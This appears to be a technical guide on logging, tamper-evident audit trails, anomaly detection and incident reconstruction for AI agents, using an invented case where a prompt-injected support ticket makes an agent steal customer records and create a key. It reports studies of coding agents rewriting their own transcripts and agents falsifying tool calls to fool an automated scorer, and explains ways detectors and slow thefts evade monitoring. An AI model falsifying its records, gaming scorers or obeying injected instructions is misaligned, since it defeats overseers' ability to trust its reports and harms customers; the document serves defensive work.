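*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) classifies deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may follow agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The supplier can require logging on its own systems and negotiate it with the carrier, but it can't do either with an unknown agent on the internet.

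The contract with the carrier could require it to log the supplier's correlation identifier, keep the entries for a year and provide them after an incident. However, Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that sharing trace data can reveal the size and structure of a workflow and who took part earlier. They suggest replacing the list of participants with an opaque identifier at the organisation's boundary. The supplier could likewise send the carrier a random value for each request and keep the link to session T-4047 in its own log. The investigator could then still join the entries without the carrier learning anything about the agents.

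If the carrier refuses to cooperate, the supplier can still record its own side of each exchange. It should send all outgoing calls through one gateway that logs the arguments, the credential's label and the reply. Many APIs also return a request number, which the supplier should keep in case the carrier later agrees to look up the matching log entry. If the carrier will issue 50 keys, giving each instance its own would make the carrier's existing log more useful without any change to its software.

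Ordinary business records can help too. If the carrier's invoice lists 412 address changes and the supplier's gateway logged only 411, the gateway may have missed a call or somebody may have used a key outside the gateway.

All this evidence stops at the carrier's API. It shows what the supplier sent and what reply it received, but not whether the carrier passed the address to another company. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened. The investigator should mark that part of the chain as unknown. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face had more evidence, because they could match OpenAI's with Hugging Face's.

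## Protecting the record from the agent it describes

The runtime keeps the fullest record of what an agent does, but it runs beside the agent, often with the same permissions. If the agent can write to the log file, so can anyone who controls the agent.

### Agents that changed their own records

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). Each keeps a transcript of its messages and tool calls, which also serves as its audit log. In "bypass" mode, the most permissive mode in the test, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts. Gemini CLI refused only because of a general command filter that was not intended to protect the transcript.

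When they resumed a saved session, all three agents also loaded a forged entry as though the user had written it, in eight out of eight runs each. A false entry can therefore change what the agent does next as well as mislead an investigator. These tests show what particular versions of the software permit, not how often this happens.

Some agents have falsified their records without an outsider telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents involved in the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. At least 96, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript differed from what the agent had run or received.

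The researchers found only small tests, though they could not rule out larger cases. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%, because their automated search missed some falsified calls that they knew about. Every transcript came from an agent that had used a message board where agents shared such methods, so the 7% is not a rate for agents in general. The agents that explained their interest in tampering wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people.

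METR found no sign that any agent had managed to edit past entries by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. The entries already contained the false content when the system wrote them, so protecting them from later changes would not have kept it out.

Records can also be wrong without tampering. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran the coding agent SWE-agent as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent's saved record lacked tool calls that the model had requested. The runtime had rejected the replies containing those calls, for example because a reply contained several calls at once, and had recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

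Careful reading does not reliably detect tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, the best AI reviewer flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

### Where to record

There are four main places to record an agent's actions.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
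| Agent runtime | Tickets, prompts, model replies, tool calls, instance and session | Calls made outside the runtime, and anything a faulty or compromised runtime leaves out |
| Gateway | Every request and reply that passes through it | Calls that take another route |
| Server called | Every call that reaches it, by any route, and the effect | Calls to other services, and the session unless the request includes it |
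| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | The content of encrypted traffic, and which task a program served |

The supplier needs more than one of these. Its runtime has the text of the malicious ticket, but only the order API can record the calls made with K2 that evening. The agents' calls to the order API pass through the tool server, which can record them even if an intruder controls the runtime.

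A gateway is much more useful if the agent can't bypass it. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. The proxy also wrote its log under a database account that the runtime could not use. The supplier could prevent the agent from bypassing the gateway by blocking the runtime's machines from reaching the order API directly.

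Dai and colleagues then compared the runtime's record with the outside one. An entry found only in the outside record is an omission, and one found only in the runtime's record is an invention or an alteration. In 28 runs, they made a runtime omit a reply or invent a sentence. The runtime's own tamper-evident seal looked valid every time, but the comparison found all 28 falsehoods. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It correctly flagged 15 of those 84 for calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

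The operating system's record helped in a harder case, where the runtime gave the model the same false result that it wrote in the log. The runtime reported a failed software test as passed, so the record of model traffic contained the false result too. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where the test had failed. An exit code shows only whether a program reported success, so it would not reveal a false customer address in otherwise normal output.

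The model provider's records can provide a further check on the logs. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside record byte for byte. An operator that rewrote its own logs could not change those copies. The supplier also rents its model, so it should find out whether the provider keeps such copies and for how long.

These results come from five coding agents on fourteen tasks, none longer than seven minutes, so they are weak evidence about sessions that last for days. The overhead looks manageable. The outside record needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the agents rewrote their whole file at every step. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action for checking the action before it runs and writing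 a tamper-evident record. That would add about a sixth of a second to a support ticket with 20 calls.

### HANSARD's five recording points

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a fuller arrangement for systems of several agents. They assume that the agents may try to defeat a later investigation and that part of the logging system may help them. Recorders outside the agents' control therefore capture five kinds of event:

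1. a call to the model
2. a call to a tool
3. a message from one agent to another
4. a write to memory
5. a delegation of authority

The supplier's tool server covers only the second point. Adding a recorder for memory writes would be valuable because it would show instance 17 saving the malicious instructions in a file that a later session might read. The third and fifth points matter once an instance starts sub-agents.

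Before the system starts work, its operator also signs and publishes a list of the channels the system records and the channels it is known not to record. An investigator who finds no record of an event can then tell whether a record disappeared or was never made. The list also limits how strong a conclusion the investigator may draw.

Sardianos and colleagues call their proposal "an architecture, not a system". They have not tested it, and they leave open whether recording all five points is practical at the speed of a busy service. The design also misses any action that does not pass through one of its recorders.

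### Hash chains and sequence numbers

A tamper-evident log is built so that anyone can detect a later change to its entries. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

```
hash(n) = H(number, time, call, hash(n-1))
```

Suppose the supplier's tool server numbers each call from instance 17 as it arrives and sends the entry to a separate log store, which adds the hashes. Here are five invented entries from the afternoon of the theft, with the hashes cut to four characters:

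```
no.  time      call                  previous  hash
171  14:38:02  GET /customers/5127   b40e      7c19
172  14:38:14  GET /customers/1894   7c19      e2a5
173  14:38:26  POST /keys            e2a5      09df
174  14:38:38  GET /customers/6340   09df      51b8
175  14:38:51  GET /customers/2275   51b8      d76c
```

Once a minute the log store sends its latest number and hash to an outside party. At 14:39 it sends 175 and d76c.

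An intruder who can write to the log store wants to hide the creation of K2, so they change entry 173 to look like an ordinary read. When an investigator recomputes that entry's hash, the result is no longer 09df. The intruder could store the new hash in entry 173, but it would not match the copy of entry 173's original hash stored in entry 174. To hide the change, they have to recompute all three hashes from 173 onward, which takes a fraction of a second. The chain is then consistent again, but its last hash is no longer d76c.

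If the intruder deletes entry 173 instead, the numbers jump from 172 to 174, and the previous hash in entry 174 does not match the hash of entry 172. The intruder can renumber the later entries and recompute their hashes, but then the log ends at 174, and the outside party has a record that it reached 175.

Removing entries from the end of the log is easier. If the intruder removes entries 174 and 175, the remaining numbers have no gap and every remaining hash is correct, so the loss can be detected only by comparing the log with the outside copy. Entries written after 14:39 don't have that protection until the next message at 14:40.

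| What happens | Recompute the hashes | Check the numbers | Compare the last entry with the outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder alters 173 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Intruder alters 173 and recomputes the hashes | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Intruder deletes 173 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Intruder deletes 173, renumbers and recomputes | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Intruder cuts off 174 and 175 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
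| Entry 173 never reaches the log store | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Outsider calls the API directly with K2 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The sixth case is the best reason for having sequence numbers as well as hashes. If the network loses entry 173 on its way to the log store, the store links 174 to 172 and produces a valid chain. The gap is visible only because a different machine assigned the numbers. HANSARD raises an alarm about such a gap as soon as the next entry arrives.

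Signing log entries helps if the intruder can't use the signing key. An intruder who controls a log store that signs entries automatically can rewrite entries and sign them again.

### Sending digests to an outside party

The outside party receives only a digest, a hash that represents the whole log up to that point, so it learns nothing about the supplier's customers. Digests are small enough that the supplier could keep them for years after deleting the content, as Sardianos and colleagues recommend.

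The party that holds the digest has to be independent of the operator, and everyone who checks the log has to receive the same digest. Otherwise a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, show one to an auditor and the other to a customer, and have both pass every test.

Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, describes a working arrangement in which software from Munoz's company, Keel API, combines the latest hashes of all its chains into one signed checkpoint. (SCITT stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, an IETF framework for signed statements.) Outside time-stamping services then certify when the checkpoint existed. They certify each checkpoint, not each entry, so a longer interval between checkpoints leaves new entries uncovered for longer.

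To check one entry in a simple chain, a verifier needs every entry between that entry and a checkpoint. If the supplier published one checkpoint a day, the verifier could need up to 240,000 entries. A Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines hashes in pairs, reduces this to about 18 hashes. Munoz's software uses the simple chain, which is easier to build, and the draft suggests frequent checkpoints to keep the checks short.

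### Signed permits and closing records

Munoz's main proposal is to sign two records for each action that an agent takes, one before it and one after.

1. A policy check decides whether to allow the request. The issuer signs a Permit with the decision, the agent, the action, the policy version and a hash of the request.
2. If the answer is yes, the system sends the request.
3. The issuer signs a Closure Record with a hash of the request as sent, hashes of the reply, and the outcome.
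4. Later, a verifier checks both signatures and their places in the chain, and confirms that the two request hashes match.

The Permit shows that a decision preceded the action, which an ordinary log entry written afterwards cannot do. An investigator who finds a Permit without a Closure Record also knows that an approved action has no recorded outcome. The pair would not have prevented or exposed the supplier's theft, because the policy allowed instance 17 to read those records.

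In Keel API's software, the Closure Record contains a copy of the Permit's hash, not a new measurement of what the system sent. Comparing the hashes can therefore reveal that somebody replaced one of the records, but not that a different request went out. The software does compare the requests just before sending when traffic goes through its own proxy, but it does not sign the result.

The hash also covers only the body of a request, according to a companion draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026). When the supplier's tool server sends `GET /customers/2093`, the customer number is in the address, so somebody could change it to 7716 after the decision and the hashes would still match. The draft suggests adding a signature that covers the address, but Keel API has not implemented this.

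Both drafts are one person's proposals, and no IETF group has adopted them. Munoz acknowledges their main limit, which is that events nobody recorded "are not detectable by this profile in isolation".

### Unaltered but incomplete logs

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and completeness if it contains every event it should. Hash chains, signatures and outside digests protect integrity. They help with completeness only when an event has already received a number or an entry.

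Zhao illustrates the difference with the invented firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's signed and chained log passes every check. It records three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell from the signatures which of these happened.

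Zhao also proves that no test of the agent's log alone can always determine whether the agent broke the rules. Suppose there are two possible histories of the supplier's afternoon. In the first, instance 17 makes ten permitted calls and logs them all. In the second, it makes the same ten calls and an eleventh that breaks the rules, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both. A result of "no violations" would be wrong for the second history and "a violation" would be wrong for the first, so the test can safely report only that the log is inconclusive.

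The proof assumes that no other record captured the eleventh call. If the order API logged it, the two histories no longer look the same.

A single authentic log entry may be enough to show that an agent broke a rule, but showing that it never did requires evidence about every call.

### An acceptance test

The supplier can test its logging before relying on it. Zhao recommends first specifying the claim, including the policy, the period, the records, who writes them and the rule for deciding. For example, the supplier might claim that every call a support agent makes to the order API during the test is in the tool server's log, with the correct instance and session. The supplier then uses Zhao's three conditions to determine what to test.

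The first condition is that an independent record covers the agent's calls. To test this, a script makes 1,000 known calls on a test copy of the system and notes which instance and session made each one. The calls should include awkward cases, such as several tool calls in one model reply, a retry after a broken connection, a restart mid-session and a call by a sub-agent. Staff then use the correlation identifier to check that each entry in the tool server's log has a match in the order API's log, and vice versa.

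Suppose the order API logged all 1,000 calls and the tool server logged 990. Of those 990 entries, 970 have the correct instance and session according to the script's notes.

```
coverage     =  990 / 1,000  =  99%
attribution  =  970 / 1,000  =  97%
```

The attribution figure must be a share of all calls. Dividing 970 by 990 would give 98%, which is too high because it leaves out calls missing from the log. Each entry must also name the right instance, since a wrong name is worse than a blank. Nian and colleagues define similar measures, but their attribution measure requires the whole chain of responsibility, including the user and any agents in between.

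They leave the pass mark to each organisation. In a scripted test, the supplier should explain every miss, because the misses may not be random. If the ten missing calls all came from replies with several tool calls, an intruder could use such replies to stay out of the log. Even if a test of 1,000 calls finds no misses, and misses are random, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 720 missing calls a day at the supplier's volume.

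The second condition is that an approval covers the arguments that determine an action's effect. A tester could check this by having a person approve sending parcel 61407 to one address and then submitting the request with a different address. The records should show that no approval covers the second address.

The third condition is that the log must be complete as well as unaltered. On a copy of the log, testers should alter an entry, delete one and cut off the end, then repeat each change with the hashes recomputed. At least one check should fail every time. They should also call the order API directly with a test key. Every hash will still be correct, but comparing the API's calls with the tool server's log should reveal one that the log is missing. Zhao proposes a similar exercise with planted violations and deleted records but has not tried it.

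Testers should also try to change the log with each tool the agent has. Li and colleagues found that a restriction in one tool often did not apply to another, so one blocked attempt is weak evidence that the log is protected. The supplier should repeat the whole test with every new release, and can compare the two logs daily in normal operation.

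## Detecting a compromised agent from its records

The supplier wants to learn of a theft like instance 17's while it is happening. The simplest alarm counts calls and goes off when there are unusually many. How well it works depends on whether it counts them per key, per instance or per session.

### Call counts

Suppose each of the 50 instances makes 200 calls an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 40, and the instances vary independently. The standard deviation measures how far the hourly counts typically stray from their average. For a sum of independent counts it grows with the square root of their number, so the total under K1 averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 283. Instance 17 then makes 300 extra calls:

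```
all calls under K1   300 / (40 × √50)  ≈  300 / 283  ≈  1.1 standard deviations
instance 17 alone    300 / 40                        =  7.5 standard deviations
```

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would sound at about 10,850 calls an hour for K1 and 320 for a single instance. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the alarm on K1 has about a 3% chance of sounding during the theft, while the alarm on instance 17 will almost certainly sound. Counting calls per session works even better, because an ordinary ticket takes about 20 calls and a session with more than 300 stands out without any statistics.

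The test that raised the alarm on instance 17 will also raise false alarms. Testing 50 instances every hour makes 1,200 tests a day, and a normally distributed count is more than three standard deviations above its average in about 0.135% of tests, which gives about 1.6 false alarms a day. Real counts often have more extreme hours than a normal distribution would. In the worst case, a distribution with the same average and standard deviation could exceed the threshold in 10% of tests, or 120 times a day. The supplier should therefore run the test on a few weeks of old logs before choosing a threshold.

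The instances are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a busy Monday raises all 50 counts together. This makes the total under K1 vary more, so a single theft is even harder to detect from that total. For the per-instance alarms, the supplier can correct for busy hours by comparing each instance with the other 49 in the same hour.

The total is still worth monitoring, because a malicious tool description could affect every instance at once. If each of the 50 instances made 30 extra calls an hour, each one's count would be less than one standard deviation above its average, but the total would be 5.3 standard deviations above its average.

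### A slow theft

Suppose the malicious ticket had instead made instance 17 save its instructions to a memory file, and the agent then read 15 unrelated records an hour for 20 hours. The thief would get the same 300 records. In any one hour the extra calls amount to 0.4 standard deviations, and over the whole period they come to

```
300 / (40 × √20)  ≈  300 / 179  ≈  1.7 standard deviations
```

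An analyst who knew when the theft began and counted the calls from that hour on would still have to wait 64 hours for the expected excess to reach three standard deviations. By then the agent would have read 960 records.

A baseline that the supplier keeps updating may never reveal the theft. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, warns that statistical baselines can lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists, because they come to include it as normal. If the supplier recalculates instance 17's average from the last 14 days, the 15 extra calls an hour gradually raise that average.

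### Rules based on identity and session

Each of the 300 reads was suspicious on its own because the agent read a record that did not belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. The supplier can check for this mismatch directly, along with four other signs of compromise.

| Sound an alarm when | Information to compare | What it catches at the supplier | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
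| A record belongs to somebody other than the session's customer | `principal` and the owner of `target` | All 300 reads, fast or slow | A colleague asks about a shared order |
| An agent type uses an endpoint for the first time | `action`, `target` and the type's history | The request to `/keys` at 14:38:26 | A new release |
| An agent creates a credential | `action` | The creation of K2 at 14:38:26 | A planned key replacement |
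| A caller uses a token after its session ended | The token's session and the runtime's end-of-session entry | A token copied from a crash report | A slow request or a wrong clock |
| An API call has no matching agent activity | `correlation` in the API's and tool server's logs | The use of K2 at 19:46:52 | A late or lost log entry |

The first rule needs to look up who owns an order or customer record, but it can raise an alert on the first unrelated read. By comparison, instance 17's running count would not pass 320 until about 14:40, after the agent had read nearly 200 records and created K2.

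Suppose one ticket in 200 involves another customer's record for a good reason. At 12,000 tickets a day, the first rule would produce 60 false alarms a day. Raising an alarm only when a ticket involves three different customers would remove most of them but miss the slow theft, which takes only one or two records per ticket. The supplier would do better to count mismatches per instance. An instance handling ten tickets an hour normally produces one mismatch every 20 hours, but the slow theft produces 15 in its first hour.

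The endpoint rule has to treat `/customers/2093` and `/customers/7716` as the same endpoint, or the first request for each customer will count as the first use of a new endpoint. The history of endpoint use should cover all agents of the same type, since a single instance may not have run for long.

New credentials should trigger an alert even when an approved agent creates them. The security software company Elastic gives similar advice about agents that collect credentials or contact unusual destinations. In Microsoft's Entra, an attacker who can add a credential to an agent blueprint can take over every agent made from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) identifies the log entry to look for, "Update application – Certificates and secrets management". Entra writes the same entry for ordinary applications, so a detection rule also has to check whether the changed object is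 a blueprint.

The rule about ended sessions requires the runtime to log when each session ends. A grace period of perhaps 30 seconds allows for requests already in progress. This rule can't detect a thief who uses the token while the ticket is still open.

The supplier can compare the two logs every few minutes to find calls with no matching activity. The outsider's call with K2 is easy to spot because it has no correlation identifier. An outsider could copy an identifier from a genuine call, but the order API would then have two entries where the tool server has one. A simpler check, which Elastic offers for AWS, raises an alert the first time someone uses a long-term key from a new address.

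None of the five rules would detect an agent that misuses the data of the customer it is serving. If somebody breaks into customer 3058's account and asks the agent to redirect that customer's parcel, the principal, session and record all match. The first rule also depends on the principal being correct. An intruder who controls the runtime could start a false session for each victim, unless the authorization server requires the victim's login token.

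### Published experiments

Researchers have tried more general detectors, which score a whole session from its sequence of tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several on two collections of sessions. AgentDrift contains 12,536 sessions that a language model wrote, and AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models on artificial tasks. Their simple baseline was logistic regression on tool names and features such as session length. They compared it with a neural network that processes the sequence of calls, and with AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request.

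In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) represented each session as a graph whose links connect consecutive calls and calls that share data. The main collection, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions, and the second, ATBench, has about 500 of each. The baselines were ordinary classifiers that received the same text without the graph.

*AgentShield* (2026) describes a different method. It gives the agent decoy tools and checks the parameters of its calls.

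| Study and data | Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDrift | Logistic regression | 77% | 19% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDrift | Sequence network | 68% | 4.5% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDojo | AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90% | 17% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDojo | AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% |
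| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | Session graph | 77% | 11% |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | Decision trees without the graph | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | Decision trees without the graph | 64% | 27% |
| *AgentShield*, AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini | Decoys and parameter checks | 91% of successful attacks | 0 of 485 |

These false-alarm rates are much worse than they look, because attacks are rare. Suppose 12 of the supplier's 12,000 daily sessions are attacks. The logistic regression would catch about nine of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless sessions. Even when 2% of sessions are attacks, Abbasi and colleagues calculate that the regression gives 12.2 false alerts for each true one. *AgentShield* has the most promising result, but no false alarms in 485 runs is still compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, which would mean more than 70 false alarms a day at the supplier.

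The attacks were only partly realistic. Most came from research benchmarks with artificial tasks, and none of the results in the table comes from a company's own logs. In AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no normal session, so a simple text search for those phrases would have caught nearly all of them. All the attacks in RAS-Eval target one model.

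Real attackers can also adapt to a detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text containing the malicious instructions, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether agents would still follow the padded instructions. Of the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, only one included attackers who adapt.

The experiments help explain which information a detector needs. Zavrak's detector performed modestly better than chance when it had only tool names, response lengths and a crude fingerprint of the arguments. It improved a great deal with the text of arguments and replies, but still caught only 37% of the 57 test sessions in which the attacker changed only a tool's input. Instance 17's theft was of this kind, since a permitted read and a theft differ only in the customer number.

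An agent that only partly obeys an attacker is also hard to detect. In the *AgentDrift* (2026) benchmark study, a test using simple features flagged 88% of full hijacks but only 8% of partial ones, less than the 10.5% of normal sessions it flagged.

Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. The only detector that worked on both collections was AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either. AlignmentCheck compares an agent's actions with its assigned task, so this is some evidence that such a comparison works better than learning what attacks looked like in another collection.

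The supplier would have to adapt AlignmentCheck before using it. In AgentDojo the malicious text arrives in a tool's reply, so the monitor can safely check the agent's actions against the user's request. At the supplier the malicious text is in the request itself, so the monitor might not flag the agent for reading 300 customers' records, because that matches the request. It should instead compare each action with the supplier's own rules for support tickets.

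### What current products do with agent identity

*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), from the security firm Compass Security, explains that each managed agent has an identity in Microsoft Entra with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. Microsoft Defender, which detects attacks, uses the same identity, so an analyst who receives an alert can find the agent's sign-ins and the person responsible for it.

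For agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Defender can inspect each tool call before the agent makes it, block suspicious calls and raise alerts. The default rules run in audit mode, so Scalzi recommends adding a rule that blocks suspicious actions by all agents. A beta feature also lets Defender monitor four coding agents on employees' computers through connection points that the agents' software provides, but a compromised agent might interfere with them.

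A separate Microsoft service, Entra ID Protection, learns a baseline for each agent. According to Microsoft, it looks for unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins, failed access attempts and sign-ins on behalf of a user whose account may be compromised. Microsoft describes all these detections as "offline". It uses that word elsewhere for detections that it calculates afterwards instead of in real time, so these are probably switched on, although the word led Datadog Security Labs to wonder whether they were.

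These baselines would probably have missed instance 17's theft, because the agent used its normal order system and could read many records after one sign-in. To find the theft, an analyst would need rules based on the session and the customer. Microsoft says a table in Sentinel, its log-analysis product, records agents' prompts, session IDs and conversation IDs, which would provide some of the data for those rules.

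Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview, examines agent sessions in three layers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. Statistical tests pick out unusual sessions, a language model then evaluates those sessions, and a final layer examines individual tool calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent that retrieves a whole catalogue 100 items at a time. The retrieval causes no errors and breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual.

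The layers save money because the language model reads only a fraction of the sessions, but that fraction may never include a slow theft of one or two records per ticket. The analysis also runs separately from the agent, so it can't stop a call in progress.

Language models can also combine weak signals from several logs, which is how Hugging Face first noticed the July 2026 intrusion, according to Elastic.

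### Model updates and short-lived instances

In a survey by Abnormal AI, nearly half of the security professionals rated their organisations not at all effective at defining normal behaviour for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. Pogorelec (2026) reports the survey in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* and explains that an agent may choose steps nobody specified and use systems its user never touches.

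This is a good argument against relying on call counts, but a much weaker one against the rules above, because only the endpoint rule needs a history of normal behaviour. The others compare a call with its task, its session or another log, or flag every new credential. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, similarly concludes that behaviour alone is not enough and recommends combining it with identity.

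Baselines fail when the agent changes. Suppose a new model checks its work more often, and each instance now makes 230 calls an hour instead of 200. If the alert threshold stayed at 320 calls an hour, the supplier would get about 15 false alarms a day instead of 1.6. If the new model made only 150 calls an hour, a thief could add almost 170 an hour to each instance without reaching the threshold.

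New tools can raise a detector's false-alarm rate more than a change in volume does. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from detectors trained on them, the logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% and the sequence network's from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the network's rate between 5% and 7%.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated employees. Ordinary business changes (a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday) raised the baseline detectors' false alarms from 317 to 393 a day. False alarms rose from 30 to 35 a day for a method that raised an alarm only when several rare signs appeared together.

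The supplier should therefore keep a separate baseline for each combination of agent build and model version, using the `versions` field in its records. It could first run a new version on five instances for a day. That would give 120 hourly counts, enough to estimate the new average to within about seven calls if the counts are independent. Staff can rely on the session rules until the new baseline is ready. They should exclude any hours under investigation from the baseline, so that a theft does not become part of it.

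If all 50 counts shift in the same hour, an unannounced change to the rented model is one likely explanation, though staff still need to rule out an attack on all the instances.

An instance that runs for ten minutes doesn't build up a useful history of its own. One of Microsoft's detections for human users stays off for at least five days while it learns a new user's habits. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes adding a shared baseline for all users in the same role. The supplier could likewise compare a new instance with earlier instances of the same build that handled similar tickets.

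Even with a shared baseline, each instance produces little data to test. At the supplier's rates, an instance makes about 33 calls in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 16. A theft at 300 records an hour would add 50 calls in that time, or 3.1 standard deviations, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would miss it almost half the time. The rule about other customers' records would still detect the theft the first time the agent read one.

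It is also harder to connect traffic to an agent that runs only briefly. Pogorelec cites a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team might see the traffic but not know which agent produced it. Naming each instance solves that problem, but a thief could still spread 300 reads across 30 instances, ten each. To detect this, the supplier has to add up the mismatches across every instance that shares a parent agent, a memory file or a customer's ticket.

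## Reconstructing what a compromised agent did

On the morning of 29 July, the supplier's daily check flags session T-5371, in which instance 17 read the records of 300 customers unrelated to its ticket. Nobody has noticed K2 yet, and it still works. This example assumes that the supplier kept the fuller log, in which the order API records the instance, session and customer for each call. It also assumes that the runtime logs the start and end of each session and every use of a memory file, and keeps prompts and replies in an encrypted store.

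### The procedure

1. Preserve the logs and the agent's state. Stop all scheduled deletion and copy the logs to a place the agent cannot write to. Copy the instance's message list, memory files and settings as well.
2. Contain the agent. Pause the instance, and revoke any credential it is known to have created.
3. Pull the suspect session, meaning every entry that carries its session number, from every log.
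4. Trace back from the first improper action to the content that entered the session before it, such as a ticket, a web page, a memory file or a tool's reply.
5. Trace forward to everything the session wrote, sent or created, including files, messages, memory entries, credentials and sub-agents.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for each identity or credential that the session reached, until no new ones turn up.
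7. Check the result against a second record that the agent could not write to.
8. List the gaps.

The first two steps can conflict. If the agent is still stealing data, staff should contain it at once and accept some loss of evidence. Pausing an instance usually loses little evidence, whereas restarting it clears the message list from memory. At the supplier, staff can also block requests to `/keys` at the order API. No support agent needs to create keys, so the other 49 instances can keep working.

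Investigators should log their own actions too, or someone may later mistake a key they revoked or a file they copied for the intruder's work. Sardianos and colleagues require this in HANSARD, where every intervention triggered by live monitoring goes into the same record as the agents' actions.

### The theft in twelve records

The order API has 302 entries for session T-5371: one order lookup, 300 reads of other customers' records and the creation of K2. The investigator can explain what happened using five of these entries, five from the runtime's log and two from the evening.

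```
 1  runtime    14:02:07  instance=17  session=T-5371  opened  customer=3058
 2  order API  14:03:11  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  GET /orders/88341
 3  order API  14:03:24  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  GET /customers/6018
 4  order API  14:09:40  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  GET /customers/2093
 5  order API  14:38:26  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  POST /keys  created=K2
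 6  order API  15:01:31  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  GET /customers/3377
 7  runtime    15:01:44  instance=17  session=T-5371  memory write  notes-3058
 8  runtime    15:01:52  instance=17  session=T-5371  reply sent  customer=3058
 9  runtime    15:01:53  instance=17  session=T-5371  ended
10  runtime    16:20:15  instance=23  session=T-6447  memory read  notes-3058
11  order API  19:46:52  key=K2  from=203.0.113.77  GET /customers/5120
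12  order API  20:24:10  key=K2  from=203.0.113.77  GET /customers/1187
```

The agent's first improper action was to read customer 6018's data (record 3). The prompt before that action contained the agent's standing instructions, the ticket and the result of the order lookup. The ticket contained hidden instructions to collect customer records, create a key and put both in the reply. The session had not loaded a memory file by then, so the hidden instructions came in with the ticket.

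Tracing forward, the investigator finds three things that outlived the session. K2 (record 5) is the most urgent, and staff should revoke it as soon as they see that entry. The stored copy of the reply to customer 3058 (record 8) contains the details of the 300 customers and a marker where the redaction software removed K2's secret string, which shows that the key left the company in that reply.

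The session also saved a note about customer 3058 (record 7), and the note includes a shortened version of the hidden passage. Instance 23 loaded the note at 16:20, when the customer wrote again. The entries for session T-6447 show a single call, a lookup of the customer's own order, so instance 23 read the instructions but did not act on them. The supplier should remove the note but has no reason to stop the instance.

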